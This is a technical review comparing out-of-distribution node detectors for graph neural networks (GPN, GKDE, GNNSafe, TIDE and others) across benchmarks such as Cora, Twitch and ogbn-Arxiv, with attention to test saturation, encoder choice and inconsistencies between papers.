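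On ogbn-Arxiv, papers from before 2015 are ID and those from 2018 to 2020 are OOD. Both periods cover the same subjects, and each paper's features are 128 numbers computed from the words of its title and abstract. A detector must detect gradual changes in vocabulary and citation habits. New papers usually cite older ones, so a network that keeps those links would test averaging when ID and OOD papers are connected, as they are in practice. Wu and colleagues do not state whether they kept links between the periods.

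The shift grows with time. MSP's AUROC was 61.7% for 2018, 63.1% for 2019 and 67.0% for 2020. This test is one of the more neutral ones because no method's assumptions match it especially well. AUPR is less useful for comparing the years. MSP's AUPR rose from 66.0% for 2019 to 90.9% for 2020, far more than its AUROC. Wu and colleagues treat ID nodes as the positive class, so a smaller number of papers from 2020 would explain most of the jump.

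### When good detectors all score 99%

A test is saturated when good methods score so highly that it no longer separates them. Several of the tests on Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS are saturated. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Test | MSP | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo, structure | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Amazon Photo, features | 97.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Amazon Photo, withheld classes | 94.0 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
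| Coauthor CS, structure | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.99 |
| Coauthor CS, features | 97.1 | 99.6 | 99.97 |
| Coauthor CS, withheld classes | 94.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

On Amazon Photo with random links, even MSP ranks 98.3% of pairs correctly, so another method can improve on it by at most 1.7 points. OOD exposure adds 0.2 points to GNNSafe there, compared with 28.5 on Twitch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic shifts are strong enough to make exposure unnecessary.

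FPR95 can still show differences between methods when AUROC is high. With withheld classes on Amazon Photo, MSP accepted 26.7% of OOD nodes and GNNSafe 6.6%, although their AUROCs differed by only 3.4 points. But FPR95 can also saturate, as it did with random links on Amazon Photo, where it was 0.00% for both GNNSafe and GNNSafe++.

A test on which good methods score near-perfectly can still identify a method that fails, such as GPN with random links on Coauthor CS, but it cannot show which of the good methods would do better on a harder shift. Averaging results over many datasets can hide this problem, because easy tests raise the average of every good method.

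### Shifts in structure alone

In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) create harder tests from the structure of existing graphs. They sort the nodes by a structural property and treat one half as ID and the other as OOD. The classifier trains on 30% of all nodes, drawn at random from the ID half. The OOD test set is the 40% of all nodes at the OOD end of the ranking. Both halves stay in the same graph, and the authors do not deliberately withhold any classes.

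They use three properties:

- Popularity is a node's PageRank, which is high for nodes that a random walker visits often. Unpopular nodes are OOD.
- Locality is the Personalized PageRank from the most popular node in the graph. Nodes far from that starting point are OOD.
- Density is the local clustering coefficient, the share of possible links between a node's neighbours that exist. If a node has four neighbours, six links between them are possible, and three actual links give a coefficient of 0.5. Nodes with low coefficients are OOD.

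Each split resembles a way people might collect labels, such as labeling the most cited papers first or exploring a social network by following links from one user. Density is also interesting because it depends on triangles, which standard GNNs cannot count.

The six detectors were the entropy of a GCN's softmax probabilities, GPN, NatPN, ensembles of GPN, ensembles of NatPN, and deep ensembles, which compare several networks trained from different random starting points. NatPN is a density-based model related to GPN, and here it uses a GCN encoder. The six did not include GNNSafe or GKDE.

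This table gives AUROC in per cent, with softmax entropy first and GPN second.

| Dataset | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 75.7 / 67.0 | 87.1 / 73.1 | 81.6 / 71.0 |
| Citeseer | 68.0 / 62.0 | 89.9 / 69.5 | 66.9 / 57.4 |
| PubMed | 68.6 / 72.3 | 66.3 / 69.6 | 58.6 / 62.0 |
| Amazon Computer | 88.5 / 81.2 | 86.5 / 82.8 | 44.2 / 43.9 |
| Amazon Photo | 92.1 / 80.9 | 93.3 / 90.9 | 41.1 / 50.0 |
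| Coauthor CS | 83.3 / 63.4 | 85.7 / 64.8 | 50.9 / 56.8 |
| Coauthor Physics | 86.6 / 67.5 | 87.7 / 74.1 | 37.5 / 51.0 |
| Mean | 80.4 / 70.6 | 85.2 / 75.0 | 54.4 / 56.0 |

GPN has room to improve on all of these tests, and softmax entropy beat it on six of the seven datasets for both popularity and locality. Deep ensembles had the highest mean for locality, 89.1%, but only 58.7% for density.

Density scores below 50% mean that the classifier was often more certain about OOD nodes than about in-distribution nodes, probably because this OOD group includes hubs. A product with hundreds of links usually has a low clustering coefficient because most of its neighbours do not link to one another. But having many neighbours can also make its class easy to predict.

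Bazhenov and colleagues found that the popularity split also changes the number of links per node, and that the locality split also changes the balance of classes. A detector could do well on the locality split partly by detecting classes that are rare in the training region. GKDE and GNNSafe would probably do well on this split, because distance separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution nodes and most neighbours belong to the same group. The popularity split should be harder for GNNSafe, since unpopular nodes often link to popular ones. These are predictions based on how the methods work, not measured results.

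The share of OOD nodes also affects the results. When Bazhenov and colleagues reduced it from 50% to 10%, the mean AUROC of softmax entropy fell from 85.7% to 73.0% for locality but rose from 52.1% to 63.2% for density. These means include an eighth dataset, a large network of Amazon products. Changing the share moves the boundary between ID and OOD and therefore changes which nodes the detector must find.

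Better classification can make these shifts harder to detect. Bazhenov and colleagues changed the GCN's architecture, which usually improved its accuracy on OOD nodes. Entropy then became worse at detecting the popularity shift on all seven datasets and the locality shift on six. This is reasonable for a classifier, since the OOD nodes still belong to known classes. On PubMed, accuracy was 0.7 points lower on the low-density nodes than on ID nodes, so failing to flag them would cause few extra errors. On CoraML, it was 15.9 points lower, so detection would be much more useful.

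Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that natural shifts would be preferable where available. Their splits resemble some natural ones. On ogbn-Arxiv, for example, older papers have had more time to collect citations, so a split by year is partly a split by popularity. Their splits are also easy to reproduce because the graph learning library DGL includes functions for creating them.

### What a fair test set would contain

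A fair comparison would test withheld classes, changed features, changed structure and at least one natural shift. It would report the results for each separately, because an overall average depends on how many tests of each kind the researchers include. For instance, adding three more tests with separate OOD graphs would favour methods that average scores.

Each kind of shift should range from near to far. In their synthetic graph benchmark, Cai and colleagues create a new class by rotating a known class's typical feature vector by 15, 30 or 60 degrees. Larger angles take the new class further from the known ones. Even at 60 degrees, the AUROCs of eight detectors ranged only from 45.1% to 63.6%. A simple density model of the raw features reached about 80%, so the data did contain a usable signal. Every test should include simple checks like this one, or a count of words or links, because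 they can show that a hard test is solvable or that an easy one has a shortcut.

The OOD nodes should appear both with and without links to ID nodes. Cai and colleagues choose their OOD nodes at random, so when half the nodes are OOD, about half of every node's neighbours are too. Averaging over neighbours then gives almost no information about whether a node is OOD, which biases this benchmark against averaging. Wu and colleagues use separate graphs for ID and OOD nodes, which favours it. Papers on a new subject usually fall between these extremes. Researchers could test the same withheld papers twice, first with all their citations and then without those to ID papers. The change in each method's score would show how much it depends on those links.

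A control without any shift is also useful. Cai and colleagues divide nodes into two groups, change nothing and check whether the scores differ. For a separate graph, the same control would be an exact copy of the ID graph, which would expose the problem with GKDE's infinite distances.

Finally, the experiment should be repeated with different classes withheld. There are 35 ways to withhold three of Cora's seven subjects, and some make the test much harder than others. Stadler and colleagues average over ten random divisions of the nodes into training, validation and test sets, with ten random initializations for each. This accounts for the effect of which nodes have labels, but not the effect of which classes are withheld.

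Wu and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. Their 20 accuracy figures for the two synthetic tests on Cora are all exact multiples of 0.1%, as single runs on 1,000 test papers would give, whereas averages over several runs would almost certainly include other values. Their accuracies with withheld classes on Cora likewise match whole numbers of papers out of 316. That test has only these 316 ID papers and about 990 OOD papers, so an AUROC near 92% has a standard error of roughly one point, even if the papers are independent. GNNSafe beat MSP by 1.4 points in that test.

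## Which method won in the published comparisons?

In each of the main comparisons, the researchers tested a method of their own, and it usually came first. GPN won in 2021 and GNNSafe in 2023, and newer methods beat GNNSafe on most tests in 2025 and 2026. The rankings are therefore less informative than the sizes of the margins, the tests that produced them and the results that a second team reproduced.

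### GPN against GKDE and energy in 2021

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 other methods. The table gives the AUROC (%) of each method's epistemic score. "Energy" is a GCN's energy score without averaging over links. It is the method in the experiment most similar to GNNSafe, which did not exist yet. "Ensemble" measures the disagreement between separately trained GCNs.

| OOD nodes | Dataset | GPN, with network | GPN, without network | GKDE-GCN | Energy | Ensemble |
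|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | CoraML | 86.3 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 74.2 |
| Withheld classes | Amazon Photo | 92.0 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| Withheld classes | ogbn-Arxiv | 74.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Random zeros and ones | CoraML | 55.2 | 89.5 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 56.8 |
| Random zeros and ones | Amazon Photo | 60.5 | 75.2 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 56.0 |
| Random zeros and ones | ogbn-Arxiv | 55.8 | 93.1 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
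| Gaussian noise | CoraML | 56.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 64.9 |
| Gaussian noise | Amazon Photo | 61.9 | 100 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| Gaussian noise | ogbn-Arxiv | 55.9 | 95.5 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 66.4 |

GPN's score with the network ranked first for withheld classes on all three datasets, with a different runner-up on each. Energy was 3.1 points behind on CoraML, the ensemble 3.5 points behind on Amazon Photo, and GKDE-GCN 2.4 points behind on ogbn-Arxiv. GKDE-GCN was the least consistent of the three runners-up, coming last on Amazon Photo, 22.9 points below GPN.

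Energy and GKDE-GCN did much worse than chance on Gaussian noise in CoraML and Amazon Photo. Energy's AUROC of 0.3% means it separated the noisy nodes from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, but ranked the noisy ones as more familiar. Reversing the score would raise this result to 99.7% but lower the result for withheld classes on CoraML from 83.2% to 16.8%. The likely cause is that logits grow far from the training data, and large logits mean low energy. On ogbn-Arxiv, where ordinary features are real numbers instead of word indicators, both methods scored near 50% on the same noise.

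GPN won all nine tests only because Stadler and colleagues could choose between its two scores. The score that uses the network lost to energy on random zeros and ones in CoraML, and to the ensemble on Gaussian noise in all three datasets. The score that ignores the network won every noise test but lost to energy on withheld classes in all three datasets. Averaging over neighbors helps detect OOD nodes that are linked to each other but hides single noisy nodes, so neither score can win both kinds of test.

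### GNNSafe against GPN, GKDE and MSP in 2023

Wu and colleagues ran all the methods in their comparison themselves. They use "GKDE" to mean the trained network, GKDE-GCN. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Test | MSP | GKDE | GPN | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random links | 70.9 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Cora, mixed features | 85.4 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 93.4 |
| Cora, withheld classes | 91.4 | 57.2 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
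| Amazon Photo, random links | 98.3 | 76.4 | 97.2 | 99.6 |
| Amazon Photo, mixed features | 97.3 | 59.0 | 87.9 | 98.6 |
| Amazon Photo, withheld classes | 94.0 | 65.6 | 92.7 | 97.4 |
| Coauthor CS, random links | 95.3 | 65.9 | 34.7 | 99.6 |
| Coauthor CS, mixed features | 97.1 | 80.7 | 72.6 | 99.6 |
| Coauthor CS, withheld classes | 94.9 | 61.2 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| Twitch, other regions | 33.6 | 46.5 | 51.7 | 66.8 |
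| ogbn-Arxiv, later papers | 63.9 | 58.3 | – | 71.1 |

GNNSafe came first in every row. MSP did surprisingly well for the oldest and simplest method in the table, beating GKDE on all nine synthetic tests and GPN on seven of them. A more detailed table in the same paper gives GPN 81.8% and 93.2% on the last two Coauthor CS tests, but these scores are still below MSP's. GPN clearly beat MSP only on Cora with random links and on Twitch, where GPN was close to chance.

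GNNSafe's lead over MSP depended on the kind of shift. When the OOD nodes came from withheld classes, the lead was 1.4 points on Cora, 3.4 on Amazon Photo and 2.4 on Coauthor CS. It was much larger on Cora with random links (16.6 points) and on Twitch (33.2 points), where the OOD nodes belong to separate graphs. The 7.2-point lead on ogbn-Arxiv is probably a better guide to performance on a natural shift in a citation network.

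Some of these margins change when measured by FPR95. On Cora with random links, GNNSafe's AUROC was 10 points above GPN's. At the FPR95 threshold, however, GNNSafe still accepted 73.2% of the OOD nodes and GPN accepted 76.2%, so neither would be much use at that setting. With withheld classes, GNNSafe accepted 30.8%, MSP 35.0% and GPN 37.4%.

The GNNSafe paper reports relative improvements. The 17.0% in its abstract is the gain from GPN's 77.5% to GNNSafe++'s 90.6% on Cora with random links, a difference of about 13 percentage points. GNNSafe++, unlike GPN, was also trained with known OOD nodes. GNNSafe, which was trained without them, led GPN by 10 points, which the paper reports as 12.9%.

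GPN has no score on ogbn-Arxiv because it ran out of memory on the 24-gigabyte graphics card that Wu and colleagues used. Stadler and colleagues had trained it on the same dataset, allowing up to 64 gigabytes per run. The missing score therefore does not indicate how well GPN detects later papers.

GNNSafe had the higher overall score on Twitch, but GPN won in one of the three regions. For Spanish players, GPN had an AUROC of 53.0% and GNNSafe 49.1%, so neither was useful. GNNSafe led by 12 points for French players and 37 for Russian players. Chen and colleagues later published a comparison on the same regions and found the same order for Spanish and French players, but with very different margins. GPN led by 84.1% to 51.0% for Spanish players, and GNNSafe by 79.1% to 76.3% for French players. Their averages over the three regions, 76.1% for GPN and 62.4% for GNNSafe, imply that GPN also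 led for Russian players, by about 67.9% to 57.1%, which reverses the earlier result. Which method is better on Twitch therefore depends on both the region and the experiment.

### TIDE: the same detector with a different classifier

*What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) includes all three methods in a comparison on seven datasets. The paper's own method, TIDE, changes how the classifier is trained but keeps GNNSafe's detector.

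The classifier converts the features X and the links A into a hidden representation Z, from which it predicts the labels Y. TIDE trains it to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(X, A; Z)

The mutual information I(Z; Y) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the label. The second term penalises Z for keeping other information about the inputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective is called an information bottleneck. With β = 0, only the label-prediction term remains, as in ordinary classifier training.

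TIDE trains two helper networks alongside the classifier and discards them after training. One is an MLP that uses only the features, and the other is a GCN that gives every node the same features, so that only the links can matter. Extra penalties discourage the three networks from learning the same information. They are meant to make the classifier rely on combinations of features and links, since a mismatch between the two may reveal an OOD node.

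Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument does not show that the bottleneck separates ID from OOD nodes, so the evidence for TIDE comes from the experiments. They state that, at the optimum, the representations of ID nodes keep almost no information irrelevant to the label, and that those of OOD nodes keep at least as much. This information is measured as mutual information, which is never negative, so the second statement would hold for any nodes.

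The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the kinds of OOD nodes in each dataset.

| Dataset | MSP | GKDE | GPN | GNNSafe | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 69.5 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 95.6 |
| Citeseer | 77.7 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 84.9 | 92.3 |
| PubMed | 78.8 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| Amazon Photo | 96.5 | 67.0 | 92.6 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 95.7 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
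| Twitch | 33.6 | 46.5 | 51.7 | 66.3 | 89.7 |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 63.9 | 58.3 | – | 70.6 | 72.7 |

Wang and colleagues reran only GNNSafe and NODESAFE, using three random seeds. They copied the scores for MSP, GKDE and GPN from Wu and colleagues' 2023 GNNSafe paper, and from Yang and colleagues for Citeseer and PubMed, which that paper did not cover. GPN's 84.6% on Cora, for example, is the average of the 77.5%, 85.9% and 90.3% in the 2023 table. They also copied the error in GKDE's overall Twitch score, which is really its result for Russian players alone. Their table therefore does not independently confirm that GNNSafe beats GPN and GKDE on the five datasets from 2023.

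The rerun is still a useful check on GNNSafe. GNNSafe scored 87.6%, 92.8% and 93.2% on the three Cora tests, compared with 87.5%, 93.4% and 92.8% in the original. Its overall scores on Twitch and ogbn-Arxiv changed by only about half a point. The standard deviation between seeds on Cora was at most 0.4 points, so GNNSafe's good results there probably did not come from a lucky initialization. The rerun used the same datasets and procedure for creating OOD nodes, so it does not show how GNNSafe would do if the researchers withheld other classes.

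TIDE's gain over GNNSafe is by far the largest on Twitch. The bottleneck alone raised the AUROC from 66.3% to 73.5%. Adding the penalty for leaving dependence between features and links unexplained raised it to 87.6%, and adding the penalties for overlap between the networks raised it to 89.7%. The scoring rule stayed the same, so much of GNNSafe's difficulty on Twitch seems to come from what an ordinary classifier learns. On Cora, the bottleneck accounts for almost the whole gain, and on ogbn-Arxiv the gain is only 2.1 points.

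The main table omits DeGEM and GOLD, two strong recent rivals that Wang and colleagues tested separately. DeGEM is the separate energy model proposed by Chen and colleagues, and GOLD trains with OOD representations that it generates itself. In five tests that included both, TIDE came first only on PubMed with random links. DeGEM won on PubMed with mixed features and on Citeseer with random links, while GOLD won on Cora with withheld classes and on Amazon Photo with mixed features. When the methods could train with known OOD nodes, GNNSafe++ beat TIDE on Twitch by 95.8% to 91.5%.

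### Credal and random-set networks

Two other recent papers tested GNNSafe on withheld classes in a wider range of graphs, but included neither GPN nor GKDE. The papers' own networks predict a set of possible probabilities for each node, and a larger set indicates more epistemic uncertainty.

In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, from December 2025, the network predicts a lower and an upper probability for each class. All the probability vectors within these limits form a credal set. Aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest entropy of any vector in the set, and epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy minus the lowest. If there are two classes and the first has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the highest entropy is 0.69 and the lowest is 0.50, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.19. Narrowing the range to 0.78–0.82 reduces it to 0.06. The main version, CredalLJ, predicts from a node's representations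 at every layer of the GNN, because later layers can blur differences between neighbours.

Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026), in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, assign probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. Suppose their network, RS-GNN, assigns 0.5 to class A, 0.3 to "A or B" and 0.2 to "A, B or C". The probability of A is then between 0.5 and 1, and the width of this range, 0.5, measures epistemic uncertainty. To make a single prediction, the network divides each group's probability equally among its members, which gives A 0.72, B 0.22 and C 0.07. The entropy of these probabilities is the second uncertainty score.

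The next table gives AUROC in per cent. For the ensemble and CredalLJ, the aleatoric score comes first and the epistemic score second. For RS-GNN, entropy comes first and width second.

| Dataset | Energy | GNNSafe | Ensemble | CredalLJ | RS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 58.3 | 50.4 | 74.0 / 30.2 | 72.4 / 77.7 | 84.2 / 84.1 |
| Squirrel | 44.5 | 35.9 | 58.3 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 77.0 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
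| ArXiv, by year | 50.2 | 35.3 | 58.2 / 65.5 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 70.2 / 69.4 |
| Patents | 43.3 | 27.4 | 48.2 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 60.1 | 49.3 / 42.1 |
| Coauthor CS | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.3 / 94.8 | 86.6 / 70.9 | 85.7 / 74.6 |
| Reddit2 | 43.9 | 62.0 | 58.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 67.3 | 67.4 / 66.9 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 51.4 | 49.5 | 48.5 / 51.4 | 52.8 / 47.3 | 51.1 / 50.8 |
| Roman Empire | 52.3 | 50.3 | 46.5 / 55.4 | 31.5 / 65.7 | 69.6 / 69.4 |
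| Cora | 12.6 | 88.9 | 75.9 / 43.8 | 83.3 / 22.0 | 88.8 / 88.5 |

The credal study covered the first six datasets, with five runs per method, including its own runs of GNNSafe. Two of its authors also worked on RS-GNN, and the later paper reports exactly the same scores for energy, GNNSafe and the ensemble on those six datasets. These scores are therefore one set of measurements, and only the results on the last three datasets are new evidence about GNNSafe.

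GNNSafe's results depended heavily on the dataset. It did well on Cora and Coauthor CS, where linked nodes tend to share a class, but fell to chance or below on Chameleon, Squirrel, Patents and ArXiv, which are heterophilic. Chameleon and Squirrel group Wikipedia pages by monthly traffic, Patents groups patents by grant date, and ArXiv groups papers by publication year, rather than by subject. A "new class" in these four datasets is therefore a range of traffic or dates that the training labels did not cover.

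ArXiv is the same citation network as ogbn-Arxiv, yet GNNSafe scored 35.3% here and 71.1% in its own paper. The two results may be compatible. In the 2023 test, the OOD papers were newer than the ID papers. If the five groups of years run from oldest to newest, the credal study withheld the two oldest. A tendency to give older papers lower energy would then help GNNSafe in the 2023 test and hurt it in the credal study.

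On Patents, reversing GNNSafe's score would give 72.6%, higher than any method in the table. The score evidently contains information about the OOD nodes, but a user would need some labelled examples of them to know whether high or low scores indicate OOD.

*Credal Graph Neural Networks* describes CredalLJ as the best method on all four heterophilic graphs, but this counts its epistemic score on Chameleon and Squirrel and its aleatoric score on ArXiv and Patents. A user who chose the epistemic score in advance would do slightly better with the ensemble on ArXiv and Patents. Either score still beat GNNSafe by a wide margin on the heterophilic graphs. CredalLJ also classifies less accurately than an ordinary GNN. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at best 75.4% on Coauthor CS, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary GNN, and 27.3% on Reddit2, compared with 79.5%.

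RS-GNN's two scores usually agree, which is an advantage. It beat GNNSafe on seven of the nine datasets, although both were near chance on Amazon-Ratings and RS-GNN was below chance on Patents. GNNSafe won by 9 points on Coauthor CS and tied on Cora, with 88.85% against 88.84%. Woodley and colleagues don't claim that RS-GNN is always better. They report that its results on Patents and Reddit2 varied widely between configurations, and warn against judging it by the best run. They also note that Chameleon and Squirrel contain duplicate nodes, which can leak information from the training set into the test set.

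CaGCN, which recalibrates the logits of a trained GNN without changing the order of the classes, reached 91.1% on Reddit2 and 96.4% on Coauthor CS, well above RS-GNN on both. The 12.6% for energy on Cora looks like an error, because averaging similar energies over links should not raise it to GNNSafe's 88.9%. Reversing the sign of the energy score would give an AUROC of 87.4%, close to GNNSafe's.

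Woodley and colleagues also built graphs of road users from two driving datasets, ROAD and nuScenes, but compared RS-GNN only with an ordinary GNN. When they withheld two kinds of road user from ROAD, the entropy of RS-GNN's predictions had an AUROC of 66.2%, against 42.5% for the ordinary network. When they trained on ROAD and used nuScenes as the OOD data, the AUROC was 5.3% for RS-GNN and 0.1% for the ordinary network. Both networks were far more confident about nuScenes than about ROAD, so RS-GNN's set-valued predictions did not prevent the failure that Gaussian noise had caused for energy scores.

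### Which results agree across papers

The most consistent result among the three methods is that GPN beats GKDE. It did so in the experiments of Stadler and colleagues, in nearly all of those by Wu and colleagues, and in the Twitch results of Chen and colleagues. The clearest exception is Coauthor CS with random links, where GPN ranked most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution nodes in the wrong order. GKDE's results relative to energy vary more. For withheld classes, GKDE was 8 points ahead of energy on ogbn-Arxiv, 1 point behind on CoraML and more than 10 points behind on Amazon Photo.

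GNNSafe beat GPN on all nine synthetic tests in its own paper, and it also had the higher averages on Citeseer and PubMed in the TIDE comparison. On Twitch, GNNSafe had the higher average in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, but GPN did in those of Chen and colleagues. All four papers that compare the two methods were written by researchers proposing energy-based detectors (GNNSafe, NODESAFE, DeGEM and TIDE), who had more reason to get good results from an energy score than from GPN. Some of their figures for GPN were copied from earlier papers.

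Whether GPN beats an ordinary classifier varies from paper to paper, even for the same kind of shift. For withheld classes on Amazon Photo, GPN scored 92.0% in the 2021 experiments and 92.7% in the 2023 experiments, while detection with a GCN's energy score went from 79.6%, well below GPN, to 93.8%, slightly above it. Bazhenov and colleagues, who were testing new kinds of shift rather than a detector of their own, found that softmax entropy usually beat GPN on their popularity and locality splits.

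None of the GNNSafe comparisons described here repeats the test that suited GPN best, in which a single node has random features and its neighbours are unchanged. GNNSafe would probably do poorly on it, because plain energy gave CoraML nodes with Gaussian noise much lower energies than ordinary nodes, and GNNSafe's averaging would spread those low energies to the neighbours without reversing the order. GPN's score without the network detected all of those noisy nodes, so on the published evidence it is the better choice for corrupted features.

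## Did the compared methods have the same encoder, tuning and training data?

They did not. In the 2023 comparison, GNNSafe shared its encoder with the detectors borrowed from image recognition, but GPN and GKDE used their own public code. Across papers, the teams also used different numbers of labels, held out different classes and put different effort into tuning. Some of these differences are large enough to change a ranking.

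### The encoders in the 2023 comparison

In their main text, Wu and colleagues write that every model uses a GCN with two layers and 64 hidden units as its encoder, to keep the comparison fair. In their appendix, they list that encoder only for MSP, ODIN, the energy score with and without OOD exposure, and Mahalanobis, which measures distances to the training examples of each class. For GKDE and GPN, they used the public implementations, started from the published settings and did "some fine-tuning for different datasets". GPN's published encoder is an MLP, so the main text is probably wrong about GPN. It may be roughly right about GKDE, whose trained network is a GCN with a different output layer and loss.

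GPN's MLP is about as large as the GCN. On Cora, the first layer of either encoder has 1,433 × 64 weights, or about 92,000, and GPN's normalizing flows add about 1,300 parameters for seven classes. The encoders differ in their input, since only the GCN uses the words of a node's neighbours.

GPN's ID accuracy on Cora was 0.6 to 2.5 points higher than GNNSafe's, so the MLP did not make it a poor classifier there. But on Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, GPN's accuracy was 2.8 to 5.7 points lower. Poor tuning may be the cause. When Stadler and colleagues withheld classes from Amazon Photo, GPN reached 94.0% and an ordinary GCN 94.2%. Wu and colleagues used roughly twice as many labels per known class, and the GCN's accuracy was higher, at 95.8%, but GPN's was lower, at 90.1%. This evidence is only suggestive because the two teams withheld different numbers of classes.

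### Why GPN cannot simply take a GCN encoder

Giving every method the same GCN would equalise the encoders but remove part of what defines GPN. GPN processes features first and links second, and Stadler and colleagues call this order a key element of the model. It lets GPN compute one score from a node's own features and another from the neighbourhood, and their proofs rely on this separation.

A GCN mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours from the first layer, so a density fitted to its output would describe the node and its neighbours together. GPN would then have no score that excludes network effects. The theorem for the second axiom would also lose its meaning, because it concerns how a node's evidence responds to a neighbour's own feature evidence, which would not exist as a separate quantity.

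Stadler and colleagues are more cautious about the first axiom and say only that it is unclear whether models like the GCN satisfy it. For a node with no links, a GCN puts a weight of 1 on the node's own features and works exactly like an MLP, so the argument that evidence vanishes far from the training data applies as much as it does to GPN. The argument becomes difficult to apply when the node has neighbours.

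A GPN with a GCN encoder is a different method, similar to CUQ-GNN, and its results would not be evidence for or against the original GPN. GNNSafe's encoder is easier to change, because GNNSafe works with any encoder that outputs logits, including an MLP. An MLP followed by GNNSafe's averaging would process features and links in the same order as GPN, so comparing the two would mostly test GNNSafe's energy score against GPN's density estimate.

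### What a change of encoder does

On Cora, Wu and colleagues replaced the GCN with an MLP and with three other graph encoders: a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; JKNet, which combines the representations from all its layers; and MixHop, which mixes features from nodes at several distances. They tested MSP, the two energy scores, GNNSafe and GNNSafe++, but not GPN or GKDE.

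The graph encoders gave much higher AUROCs than the MLP overall, but the order of the detectors stayed mostly the same. On withheld classes, however, GNNSafe was competitive when it used an MLP instead of a graph encoder, apparently because GNNSafe's averaging step supplied much of the information the MLP missed. The MLP also lacked the batch normalization that all the graph encoders had, so the encoders differed in more than their use of links.

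In *GOLD*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested two of these encoders on Twitch as well as Cora and found much larger effects. GOLD is their own detector, which trains with artificial OOD representations. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The GCN rows repeat each method's published score, and the Cora rows are averages over the three kinds of OOD nodes.

| Dataset, encoder | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ | NODESAFE | NODESAFE++ | GOLD |
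|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, GCN | 66.8 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Twitch, MixHop | 72.1 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Twitch, GAT | 83.1 | 97.5 | 54.8 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| Cora, GCN | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Cora, MixHop | 88.7 | 91.3 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| Cora, GAT | 91.6 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 94.7 |

On Twitch, GNNSafe scored 16.3 points higher with GAT than with GCN. That is slightly more than its 15.1-point lead over GPN on the same dataset in 2023, so the choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of method. GNNSafe++ varied by less than 2.5 points across encoders on Twitch, which suggests that the encoder matters less when the model trains with known OOD nodes.

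NODESAFE changed the most. With the GCN it was 23 points ahead of GNNSafe on Twitch, and with GAT it was 28 points behind.

The encoder may not be the only cause of that reversal. Yang and colleagues, who proposed NODESAFE, also tested it with GAT and MixHop on Cora and report roughly the same ranking as with the GCN, with NODESAFE ahead of GNNSafe. Wang and colleagues found NODESAFE six points behind GNNSafe with both encoders. NODESAFE depends on two loss weights and on when its extra terms enter training, so settings that suit one implementation may fail in another. The GATs also differed. Yang and colleagues used two attention heads (separate sets of neighbour weights) in the first layer, and Wang and colleagues used eight.

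Some of the figures also look doubtful. NODESAFE++ has the same FPR95 (30.71%) and ID accuracy (70.56%) on Twitch with GAT and with MixHop, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two different networks. Wu and colleagues list 2,545 features per player in the Twitch data, whereas Wang and colleagues list 128.

### One method, several scores

Published results vary most for GKDE. Zhao and colleagues (2020), Stadler and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2023) each tested a GKDE-based network on Amazon Photo with some classes withheld.

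| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 93.4 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Labels per known class | 20 | about 46 | about 103 |
| Weight of the GKDE target in the loss | 0.1 | 0.001 | not stated |
| Output function | ReLU | exponential | not stated |

The scores fell as the number of labels rose, although more labels should have helped. The choice of uncertainty score doesn't explain much either, since Stadler and colleagues also tried the aleatoric score, and it reached only 73.7%.

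The weight of the GKDE target is a better explanation. Stadler and colleagues gave the target a hundredth of its original weight and got an AUROC of 69.1%, close to the 64.0% reported in 2020 without the target. Nobody has tested this by changing the weight alone on the 2021 data. The withheld classes may also account for some of the gap. Stadler and colleagues withheld three of the eight classes. The 2023 test has three known classes and four OOD classes, according to the counts that Wang and colleagues give for the same benchmark, which leaves one class in neither group.

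Even the description of a split can vary between papers. For Cora, Yang and colleagues describe four known subjects and three withheld ones, while Wang and colleagues describe three known and three withheld. Both follow the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, whose accuracies imply 316 ID test papers out of the standard 1,000. Three known subjects with 904 of Cora's 2,708 papers would give about that number, and four would give roughly twice as many. The accuracies in the NODESAFE paper also fit 316 test papers, so the split probably differs only in how it is described.

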